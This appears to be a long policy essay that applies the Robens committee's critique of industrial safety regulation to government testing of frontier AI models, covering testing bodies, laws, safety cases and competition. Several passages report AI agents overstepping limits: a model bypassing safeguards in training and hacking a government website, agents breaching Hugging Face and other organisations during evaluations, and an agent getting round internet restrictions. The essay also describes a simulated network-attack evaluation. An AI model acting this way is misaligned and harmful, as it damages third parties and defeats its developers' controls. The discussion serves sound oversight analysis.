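Inquiries investigate places where something has gone badly wrong. By Dobson's count, another 216 North Sea installations operated under the same system as Piper Alpha and did not explode. Cullen heard some evidence about neighbouring platforms, but he did not compare a sample of safe installations with unsafe ones, so superficial inspections might have been just as common on platforms that never had a serious accident.

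Suppose inspectors carried out superficial inspections on 90 per cent of platforms (an invented figure). Even if inspections had no effect on safety, there would be a 90 per cent chance that a platform that suffered a disaster had received one. An inquiry could then correctly report that the inspection was superficial, and readers could wrongly conclude that this had caused the deaths. To estimate the effect, an investigator would need to know how often platforms that had no disaster were also inspected superficially.

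Knowing the outcome also changes how investigators read the evidence. Methane reports that look like a clear warning after an explosion may have looked like a routine nuisance to managers who had seen dozens of them. That doesn't excuse the managers at Pike River, since methane at explosive levels is dangerous whether or not it ignites. But hindsight makes it harder to judge smaller lapses, such as an inspector's failure to open one more cupboard.

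Inquiries may also favour whatever the existing system lacked. Cullen found many detailed regulations, and he recommended goals. After Pike River and Grenfell, where the law already consisted largely of goals, governments added specific rules and closer supervision. This could mean that a good system needs both, or that any system looks inadequate after a disaster. Nobody has tested these reforms by introducing them at some sites and not others.

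Pike River and Grenfell show that broad duties alone are not enough to make firms take care, and neither is regular inspection under detailed rules, as Piper Alpha shows. But these disasters cannot show which kind of law prevents more deaths on average.

### Weak scrutiny under both kinds of law

People had warned of the danger before each disaster. Occidental knew from the death in 1987 that its permit system could fail, workers at Pike River reported methane almost daily, and British officials had the results of the 2001 cladding test. But no director or official with the power to stop the work acted on what others already knew.

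The officials responsible for checking safety were also poorly equipped to do so. The inspectors on Piper Alpha had inadequate guidance, those in New Zealand could not audit a mine's safety system, and the council that approved the work at Grenfell did not properly examine whether the walls complied. These weaknesses existed under detailed regulations in one case and under broad duties in the others. Changing from one kind of law to the other is therefore unlikely to achieve much unless the state also employs people who can recognise inadequate safety measures.

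The inquiries give less support to the committee's explanation that firms neglect safety because they rely on inspectors. There is little sign of this at Piper Alpha. At Grenfell, firms did rely on outside approval, but also on manufacturers, consultants and each other. At Pike River, the regulator relied on the company instead. The Department of Labour assumed that the company was managing its own risks and let it go on mining.

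## How governments test AI models

British factory inspectors have been able to enter a mill without the owner's permission since 1833, but the British officials who test AI models have no such power. AI models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and companies build them by training them on enormous amounts of text and other data. Officials mainly test models from frontier developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose models. They test whether a model could help somebody break into computers or make a weapon, and whether its safeguards against such uses work.

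### The testing bodies and their powers

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as a research body within its science department. The institute routinely tests models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. But they point out that the institute relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this.

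In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Anthropic did not hand over Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, although the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Access resumed after 17 days, whereas a factory owner could not have kept an inspector out for that long at a foreign government's request.

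The British government has so far responded with money and offers of help. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that it promised the institute another £120 million in October. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked developers to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, which they can decline. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that the institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion.

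The American testing body belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026, when officials renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A presidential order had required federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, CAISI has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politicians could alter or tone down its findings, while others hope the arrangement will bring it more money and influence.

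American testing is voluntary too. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security that asked developers for about a month of access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). On 3 August the White House said it had finalised a framework for the tests. The tests cover models' ability to hack, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that the framework was still unpublished, whereas a factory owner could read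 the fencing rule that an inspector would apply to his machines.

Governments have a good reason to keep some of a test secret. CAISSI and Scale AI developed 600 chemistry questions about processes that could produce either useful or harmful substances. Scale's policy head told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that models can learn the answers to widely circulated tests, so the questions had to be new to them. Scale tried the questions on about 30 models, which answered roughly half correctly. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. The government can keep the questions secret without hiding what it is testing for or how it will judge the result.

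Testers also lack an agreed method for evaluating AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions on their own. Sayash Kapoor, who researches such tests, told the Associated Press that evaluators used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. They could miss a serious mistake the agent had made along the way.

The European Union has given its officials much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the EU AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model for its own evaluation. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval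 to release a model.

| Testing body | How it gets access | What it can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement, often before release | Publish the result and give advice |
| US CAISSI | By agreement | Report the result; it cannot stop a release |
| EU AI Office | By agreement or legal demand | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model and impose fines |

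In all three places the developer normally decides whether to release a model, but the American government has intervened outside its voluntary tests. Earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Such interventions can have much the same effect as a prohibition notice, so developers may not be free to release whatever they like even where testing is voluntary.

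Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November 2026 a law that would require independent safety tests and let government block models it judged unsafe. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some critics want Congress to go further and ban AI too powerful for humans to control. As of December, neither proposal had become law.

### A simulated attack on a company's network

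One example of a government test is the AI Security Institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave the institute early access, according to *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

The testers began with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises. Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time.

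These exercises test skills one at a time, but a real attacker has to combine many of them. The institute had therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, from reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that human experts would need about 20 hours to do this. The testers gave Mythos Preview access to the network, told it to attack, and let it process up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. Because the model was told to attack, the result doesn't show whether it would do so unprompted.

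Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no earlier model had managed. It completed 22 steps on average. The three successes account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in all ten attempts, so the seven failures averaged:

(220 − 96) ÷ 7 = about 18 steps

That is only slightly better than the average of 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. So in most attempts Mythos Preview got little further than Opus 4.6, but when it got past the difficult middle steps it could finish. Ten attempts are too few to measure its success rate precisely. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent.

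The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because no staff or software actively defended it and there was no penalty for setting off security alerts. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once given access to the network, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against strong defences. The model failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involved industrial control systems.

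That second result was soon out of date. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the institute tested a newer version of the model in May, and it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck, since Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.37. The model's first completions of Cooling Tower are clearer evidence of progress. The model had changed noticeably in about a month, whereas a factory press would probably have changed little between inspections four years apart.

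The April result did not legally oblige anyone to act. The institute advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep proper logs. It could not order Anthropic to delay the model, limit its customers or strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic itself chose to restrict Mythos to a small group of trusted partners, including technology companies and banks, and by 2 June it had added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026).

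The officials who tested the model lacked a factory inspector's power to issue a prohibition notice. The hazards also differ, because a model's ability to find weaknesses in a network is useful to the people who defend it, whereas an unguarded cutter is a defect. The danger from a model depends largely on who can use it and how closely the developer watches them, but these tests measured the model's abilities rather than Anthropic's management.

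### What developers must do and what they promise

Most frontier developers have written their own safety frameworks, which describe the dangers the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the policies it compared provided for tests during training and before and after release. They also set conditions for halting development or release if safeguards were inadequate. But a framework alone does not bind the company that wrote it, because the company can revise it.

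California has turned part of that promise into a legal duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the California law and a European code of practice. It said its main safety policy also includes promises that go beyond what current law requires.

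The Californian law resembles the 1974 Act's duty to write a safety policy, but it also lets the state penalise a developer for not following what it wrote. The developer still largely chooses the standard. The state can enforce more against a company that promises precise tests and strict limits than against one that makes vague commitments, so the law may discourage ambitious promises.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Both requirements are prescriptive rules about reporting and checking, and neither specifies how safe a model has to be.

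The EU AI Act comes closer to the general duties of the 1974 Act. Developers of the most capable models, which pose large-scale or "systemic" risk, must assess and mitigate that risk, protect the model against theft and tampering, and test it by trying to make it misbehave. The EU Act lets developers choose their safeguards. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply, much as approved codes do under the 1974 Act.

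On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", but by November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Unlike the self-regulation the Robens committee proposed, the accord is not backed by enforceable law.

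| Source | What it asks of the developer | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own framework | Test for dangers and stop if safeguards are inadequate | Promise |
| EU AI Act | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Goal-setting duty |
| California | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents | Prescriptive rule, though the developer largely sets the safety standard |
| New York, from 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Prescriptive rule |
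| Illinois, from 2028 | Undergo an annual independent audit | Prescriptive rule |
| White House accord | Maintain internal controls and accept an outside auditor | Promise |

On 16 October 2026, three American agencies, including CAISSI's parent institute, published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they cover cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's controls. The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit gaps in security, and to assess the risks before starting a training run.

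### Safety cases for AI

Some researchers want developers to justify each model with a safety case, as operators of offshore oil installations must. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the term to mean the argument for deploying an AI system in a given context. A safety case needs more than a test result, because somebody still has to explain why the result makes the release acceptable.

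Researchers applied the idea to frontier AI in 2024. That March, *Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, described four arguments that a developer might use. The developer could argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, or that it would behave safely even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that had proved trustworthy. That October, *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that they do not pose unacceptable risk.

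Suppose Anthropic had needed a safety case for giving Mythos Preview to selected partners. After the British test, it could not have argued that the model was incapable of attacking a company network, so it would have had to rely on controls such as vetting the partners, monitoring their use and preventing theft of the model. The simulated attack is no evidence that those controls work, so Anthropic would have needed other tests, such as asking outsiders to try to get around them. It would also have had to revisit the argument in May, when the newer version proved more capable.

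Somebody must also decide whether the argument is good enough. HSE does this for offshore installations, but no British or American law gives an official that role for AI models. The European code of practice comes closest. Developers who sign it agree to send the AI Office a report explaining why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, but this commitment doesn't require them to wait for approval.

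In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea of safety cases to training. It emerged the same month that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website on health statistics. A safety case required only before release would have come too late to prevent this.

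## Whether the diagnosis fits government AI testing

The Robens committee blamed apathy on a mass of detailed rules and on inspectors who visited every few years to check them. A factory inspector compared a machine with a rule, but an official who tests an AI model measures what it can do and usually has no rule to compare the result with. The committee's argument therefore doesn't apply directly to AI companies. Some of its premises describe AI better than they described British industry in 1970, while others are plainly false of AI.

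The kind of law the committee proposed already covers some AI. HSE applies the 1974 Act to AI that affects safety in the workplaces it regulates, and it regulates AI in the design and supply of workplace machinery. If a chemical works uses a model to adjust its valves, the operator has to control that risk as far as is reasonably practicable, as it would with any other equipment. HSE has studied AI in process safety with support from the AI Security Institute, and it plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27. But this work mainly concerns how people use AI in workplaces, and it doesn't settle whether a developer should have released a general-purpose model, or trained it at all.

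### Few developers, many agents

When Payne explained the Robens inquiry to Queensland's politicians in 2018, he said workplace safety was "far too big a regime covering too many workplaces" for inspection to fix. The Chief Inspector of Factories had ruled out putting an inspector in every factory, comparing the idea with making every fifth car a police car.

Frontier AI, by contrast, has few enough companies for inspectors to cover. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) described the field as a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Six companies signed the White House accord in 2026. The British nuclear inspectorate of the early 1970s had between 1.6 and 2.4 inspectors per site, depending on which of the committee's figures one uses. At that ratio, six developers would need 10 to 15 inspectors. Even ten inspectors per company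 would total only 60, less than half the number inspecting mines and quarries in the early 1970s.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an arrangement close to what the Chief Inspector had ruled out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this the same month, according to the news agency ANI. Two years earlier, Schuett and colleagues had suggested that some regulators might be "permanently located in the developers' offices".

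Unlike a factory inspector, who had a legal right to be there, an embedded evaluator is a guest whom the company can ask to leave. The value of the arrangement will depend on who chooses and pays the evaluators, whether they can watch training as it happens, and whether they can go to the government without the company's permission. Evaluators may also come to see problems as their hosts do. Schuett and colleagues warn of this danger, which they call industry capture, when recommending that regulators and developers work closely together.

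Embedding evaluators with AI developers also makes the committee's worry about reliance more plausible. An engineer whose evaluator works down the corridor is much more likely than a 1970 factory manager to assume that somebody else has just checked. So the small number of developers makes close supervision possible, but people could start to depend on that supervision.

Each company may also have far too much AI activity for an evaluator to watch. In August 2026 METR reported on an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Someone who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 580 hours, or more than 14 working weeks. An evaluator would therefore have to rely on the developer's automatic monitoring. He would be most useful checking whether that monitoring works, much as the committee wanted inspectors to examine how a firm managed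 safety.

Mines and nuclear sites, which inspectors visited weekly or monthly, are a better comparison for government AI testing than ordinary factories. The mines inspectors could also draw on a state research establishment with about 400 staff, about 250 of them scientists and technicians. The committee wanted to bring all these inspectors into one service, but offered no evidence that frequent visits had made mine managers careless. A government that wanted to inspect AI developers closely could therefore cite British practice at the time without contradicting the committee's findings about factories.

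The number of businesses does become a problem further down the chain, where a great many of them use AI systems. Schuett and colleagues would keep close oversight for frontier developers and regulate most AI systems more lightly. Regulators therefore need a way to tell frontier models from the rest. The EU AI Act goes by the amount of computation used to train a model, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 American executive order set its threshold ten times higher. These thresholds are only a first filter, because computation is a rough guide to a model's capabilities, which are themselves a rough guide to its danger. If a developer found a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computation, that model could fall below the threshold.

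### Not much law, and slow to change

Ministers made 107 statutory instruments under the Factories Act between 1960 and the committee's report, about nine a year. The committee thought that so many rules had led people to see safety as something officials imposed. The main AI laws are only a few years old and leave most safety decisions to the company, so if a developer neglects a danger in 2026, generations of detailed regulation can't be the reason.

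AI developers may soon face a small version of the problem, as states set different requirements. California usually gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. In 1970 manufacturers of office and shop equipment complained to the committee that they had to modify their products because local authorities made different demands. AI developers might reasonably make a similar complaint about state laws, but it would be an argument for one consistent deadline, which would still be a prescriptive rule.

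The committee's complaint about slow lawmaking fits AI well. Factory regulations had recently taken an average of five years to go from first draft to law. The research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version and Epoch declared the test saturated, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. At that average pace, a regulation based on the test and first drafted on its launch day would have become law in July 2030, almost four years after the test had stopped being useful.

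Safety methods also change quickly. Schuett and colleagues' example of a specific rule is a hypothetical law requiring developers to use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they train a model to produce more of the kinds of answers that human judges prefer. Developers had relied on this method to make models refuse harmful requests, but by 2024 some research suggested that intervening in a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. Such a law would have obliged companies to keep using the older method and given them less reason to look for a better one.

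This is a good reason not to write particular tests and techniques into law, but it shouldn't keep officials from testing models, since they can change a test without asking a legislature. The AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview about a month after publishing its first results. A factory inspector in 1970, by contrast, could act only on dangers that a regulation covered.

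The law can stay current by referring to standards that experts update. *Trust and Safety* (2021) proposes this for robots and other autonomous systems, arguing that regulation will never keep pace with technology. It draws on Australian workplace law, which uses the British test of what is reasonably practicable. The proposal is about as close as writing on AI policy comes to applying the Robens model directly.

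AI has few settled standards to refer to, which makes it hard to judge whether a safeguard is reasonably practicable. An employer can find out what a machine guard costs and roughly how many injuries it prevents, but an AI developer has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If one expert puts that chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the estimated benefit of the safeguard differs by a factor of 100, and so does the amount the law would require the developer to spend. Two honest companies could reach opposite conclusions, and a court would struggle to decide which was wrong.

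The Australian approach clearly requires firms to use engineering to reduce a risk before they rely on people to behave correctly. For AI, this would mean physically disconnecting a test computer from the internet before relying on staff to configure it properly or on the model to follow an instruction to stay inside it.

### Accidents before release

Several of the most serious AI incidents disclosed in 2026 happened while developers were training or testing their models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. That month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during a training run, the Press Trust of India reported.

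A government test just before release would have come too late to prevent harm of this kind. The committee made a similar criticism of factory rules when it found that only 19 per cent of accidents on the building sites it cited involved a clear breach. But the rules on those sites dealt with the wrong causes of accidents, whereas officials testing AI may be looking for the right danger, such as a model's ability to break into computers, too late.

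Nobody can yet calculate a figure for AI comparable to the 19 per cent. These incidents are known because companies disclosed them, and a company can see what happens on its own computers more easily than what a criminal does with its model, so there could be many more harmful incidents after release than anyone has counted. The companies that disclosed accidents may also be more careful than those that didn't.

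The Robens Report has a closer parallel in its chapter on public safety. Firms seldom had to tell the Factory Inspectorate when they introduced a new process or substance, and inspectors often heard about dangerous developments "only after expensive decisions have already been taken and implemented". An official who first sees an AI model shortly before its release is in much the same position. The developer has already paid for the training and may have customers waiting, so a bad result is expensive to act on.

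To avoid discovering problems late, the committee proposed involving experts earlier. It also admired the work of H. W. Heinrich, an American writer on accident prevention, who argued in 1931 that firms should study mishaps that hurt nobody as well as those that caused injuries. An AI developer could do this by investigating every attempt by an agent to exceed its permissions, including blocked attempts. An embedded evaluator could then check whether the company had investigated them. That would mean more outside involvement during development than governments have now, so the evidence that release tests miss accidents does not justify leaving developers alone.

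### Who understands the danger and who is exposed to it

The committee gave the main responsibility for safety to those who create the risks and those who work with them, partly because they are best placed to deal with those risks. This is only partly true of AI developers. Schuett and colleagues note that the companies employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay much higher salaries than other research institutions and can give their staff unrestricted access to models. OpenAI developed training on human judgements, a method that a regulator might have been tempted to prescribe.

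Government testers may know things that the companies don't. A security service may know which groups are trying to build a weapon and which step they have been unable to complete so far. It could test whether a model helps with that step, but it might be unable to tell the developer why it ran the test. A second check is most useful when it finds faults that the first one missed, so this kind of knowledge is the best reason for governments to run their own tests instead of reviewing the company's.

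A company can know more than its regulator and still be careless. The Robens committee quoted the Aberfan tribunal's observation that a local council is often at a disadvantage against a large industrial enterprise, which has more technical expertise and may support much of the local economy. At Aberfan that enterprise was the National Coal Board, whose expertise did not prevent the disaster that killed 144 people. A government that depends on AI companies for economic growth could find it just as hard to challenge them.

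The state's testers must at least be able to follow the developer's argument. In the early 1970s, fewer than 60 per cent of general factory inspectors had a degree in a scientific or technical subject. Mines inspectors, by contrast, normally needed qualifications in mining engineering and experience of mine management. AI testing calls for people with similarly specialised qualifications and experience in AI, but the companies can outbid the government for them.

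The committee's hope that people at risk would help control the danger fits AI worst of all. A machine operator can see that a guard is missing, and since 1978 a recognised union has been able to appoint a representative to inspect the machine. Most people an AI model could harm don't work for its developer and will never see how the developer tests it. They have no equivalent of a safety representative. The developer's staff can raise concerns, but their jobs depend on the company and they don't represent the public.

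The committee had met this problem in industrial accidents that harmed the public. In 1964 the jib of a crane at Brent Cross in London fell on a passing coach and killed seven passengers. The inspectorates generally believed that rules protecting workers would automatically protect the public too. The committee was not convinced, and described "some invisible ring-fence" that left the public outside the safety system. It wanted the state to do more, by giving inspectors a duty to consider the public's safety, licensing especially dangerous installations, and making better use of planning controls to keep such sites away from homes.

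The Robens committee trusted self-regulation most where workers and managers shared a workplace and could deal with its dangers together. It turned to public authorities where the danger reached people outside. Schuett and colleagues reach a similar position, arguing that an AI accident could do more harm to other people than the developer could pay to compensate. Anyone who cites Robens in favour of leaving AI safety to the companies is ignoring what he wrote about dangers to the public, such as gas tanks near houses.

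### Apathy or competition

Nobody appears to have argued in print that government testing makes AI developers apathetic. The nearest is the common argument that detailed rules encourage companies to tick boxes, which Schuett and colleagues accept. This differs from the committee's claim that people stop making an effort because they think safety is the state's job, since a company that ticks boxes is still working hard, but at the wrong thing.

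The leading AI developers are probably not apathetic about safety in the committee's sense. They write frameworks about catastrophic risk, employ safety researchers and warn the public about their own products. One chief executive has published an essay asking the whole industry to control its pace. Developers can do all this and still neglect the duller parts of safety, such as checking how someone has configured a test network.

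Competition explains this behaviour better than apathy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to the news site Semafor. A company that had lost interest in safety would have no reason to base that decision on how close its rivals were. Altman, too, agreed in September that the industry needed to pace itself, although neither company promised to slow down alone.

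An invented example shows how this can happen to companies that care about safety. Two developers must each decide whether to spend an extra month on safety work before releasing a model. The table gives one developer's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with neither waiting. The figures include what it saves by having fewer accidents.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
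| Developer waits | +30 | −50 |
| Developer releases now | +50 | 0 |

The developer makes more money by releasing now, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both release and gain nothing, although each would have been 30 million better off if both had waited. Explaining the danger to them would not help, because they have already taken it into account, but a rule that made both wait would. If one developer had a long lead, it would lose much less than 50 million by waiting alone, which is presumably why Anthropic's new policy makes an exception for that case.

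AI developers face the same kind of production pressure that Nichols and Armstrong described among workers. The Robens committee allowed for such pressure when it made noise an exception to its preference for voluntary codes. By that reasoning, AI developers are strong candidates for binding rules.

Competition is not a complete explanation. A company can blame its rivals for something it wanted to do anyway, and outsiders can't easily tell when it is doing so. Developers have also sometimes accepted a competitive disadvantage when no law required it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Reuters report that cited the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI had just been through several embarrassing incidents and may have feared for its reputation or expected a political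 reaction, but competition did not force it to release the model.

### Principles and rules in AI policy

AI policy researchers have been having an argument similar to the one between Robens and his critics. Schuett and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, distinguish "principles" from "rules", which correspond closely to goal-setting duties and prescriptive rules. A principle might require AI developers to make their systems safe and secure, while a rule might require them to run a particular test by a particular method.

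They recommend starting with principles, having regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. The law should probably become more specific as everyone learns which precautions work. Some requirements could be specific from the start, such as the kinds of information developers must report.

The case for this approach is that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. It is easier to judge whether a safeguard is adequate than to specify one in advance. A regulator who couldn't write down how to make a model resist misuse could still hire people to try to misuse it. A broad duty also gives a company some reason to invent a better safeguard, whereas it might gain nothing by going beyond what a detailed rule prescribes. Uncertainty about what the law requires might ruin a small firm, but companies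 worth billions can afford lawyers and survive misjudging the law a few times.

Supporters of the Robens model would recognise most of this, but there are differences. The committee wanted fewer routine inspections and trusted most employers to act in good faith. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' interests conflict with the public's, and they would put officials inside the companies. They keep the committee's preference about the form of the law but drop its diagnosis, since their recommendations do not assume that outside oversight weakens a developer's sense of responsibility.

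Detailed rules are easier to enforce than a broad duty, because an official can show that a company skipped a required test far more easily than that its system was not "safe and secure". A broad duty also lets the company with the loosest idea of what counts as safe release first, which puts pressure on its rivals to adopt the same idea. A rule that sets the same minimum for everybody removes that advantage. Schuett and colleagues describe what a stricter system might include, such as a list of capabilities that no model may have or a limit on the computation used for training.

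They admit that the conflict of interest could support either side. If companies can't be trusted, a government might not want to let them interpret a broad duty. But the same companies might obey a detailed rule to the letter and defeat its purpose. British experience supports both fears, since builders exploited vague guidance on cladding and owners exploited gaps in the old fencing rules.

American nuclear power is another reason for caution, because its regulation developed in the opposite order from the one proposed for AI. Regulators began with concrete rules written by their own experts and later moved towards principles. They could start with rules because the state already had people who understood reactors. Most AI expertise is in the companies, which is why Schuett and colleagues insist on building up the regulator immediately.

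That condition is the weak point of the proposal in practice. Passing a broad duty costs a government little, but hiring the experts who can enforce it is expensive. New Zealand passed such a duty for coal mining and was left with two mining inspectors. The American testing body receives $10 million a year and has no permanent head. Until that changes, a broad duty on American developers would leave them to judge their own safety, and a few simple prescriptive rules would probably protect the public better. Requirements to report incidents, give testers access and isolate dangerous experiments are easy to describe and would not need rewriting whenever someone invents a new training method.

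### How reliance on state testers would show

Developers might not rely on government tests at all now. British and American officials can't approve a model, so a developer gains no legal protection from a good result. That would change if a law made release depend on a government's approval, as Amodei has proposed. The committee's warning about licences would then apply directly, and measurements of developers' own efforts from before the law took effect would be useful.

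The most visible sign of apathy would be a change in how companies justify their releases. Developers often publish a report on a new model's risks. If such a report cited the AI Security Institute's result on hacking but described no comparable internal test, the company would be using the state's work in place of its own. If it described both, the government's test would be supplementing the company's work. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is reassuring because the company acted on its own tests, but a single decision is weak evidence about the industry.

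Spending could show it too. Governments test mainly for certain dangers, such as hacking, and pay less attention to others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer spends 1,000 hours testing for hacking and 1,000 hours testing for manipulation of users. The government then begins to test for hacking only, and a year later the developer's figures are 900 and 1,200. The change associated with the government's test is:

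(900 − 1,000) − (1,200 − 1,000) = −300 hours

Comparing the two dangers accounts for the general growth in testing, which would otherwise hide part of the fall. A fall still wouldn't prove that safety had suffered, since a developer might sensibly leave to the government what the government does better. One would also need to know whether the developer and the government together were finding fewer faults.

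The 17 days in September 2026 when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the British institute offer a small natural test of whether the company had come to depend on the institute. A company that had should have noticed the gap, and might have delayed its plans or rushed to run extra tests of its own, while one that treated the institute as a bonus would have carried on as before. Anthropic's internal records from those weeks would be better evidence than anything its managers could say in an interview about their attitude to regulators.

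An experiment would give a clearer answer. Testers could plant known faults in copies of a model's safeguards and ask the developer's staff to find them. For a randomly chosen half of the faults, they would tell the staff that government testers were going to check the same safeguard afterwards. If the staff found fewer of those faults than of the others, they were relying on the second check, as people did in the experiment with circuit boards.

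The number of faults matters. Suppose the staff find 80 per cent of the faults when they work alone and 60 per cent when they expect a second check. With *n* faults in each group, the standard error of the difference, which indicates how far chance alone typically moves the result, is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ *n* + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ *n*)

With 10 faults in each group this comes to 20 percentage points, as large as the effect itself, so the experiment would be inconclusive. With 100 in each group it is about 6 points, and a difference of 20 would be hard to attribute to chance. Faults in the same model are not fully independent, so a real experiment would need somewhat more faults. A developer and a testing body could still run one in a few weeks, which nobody could have done with British factories in 1970.
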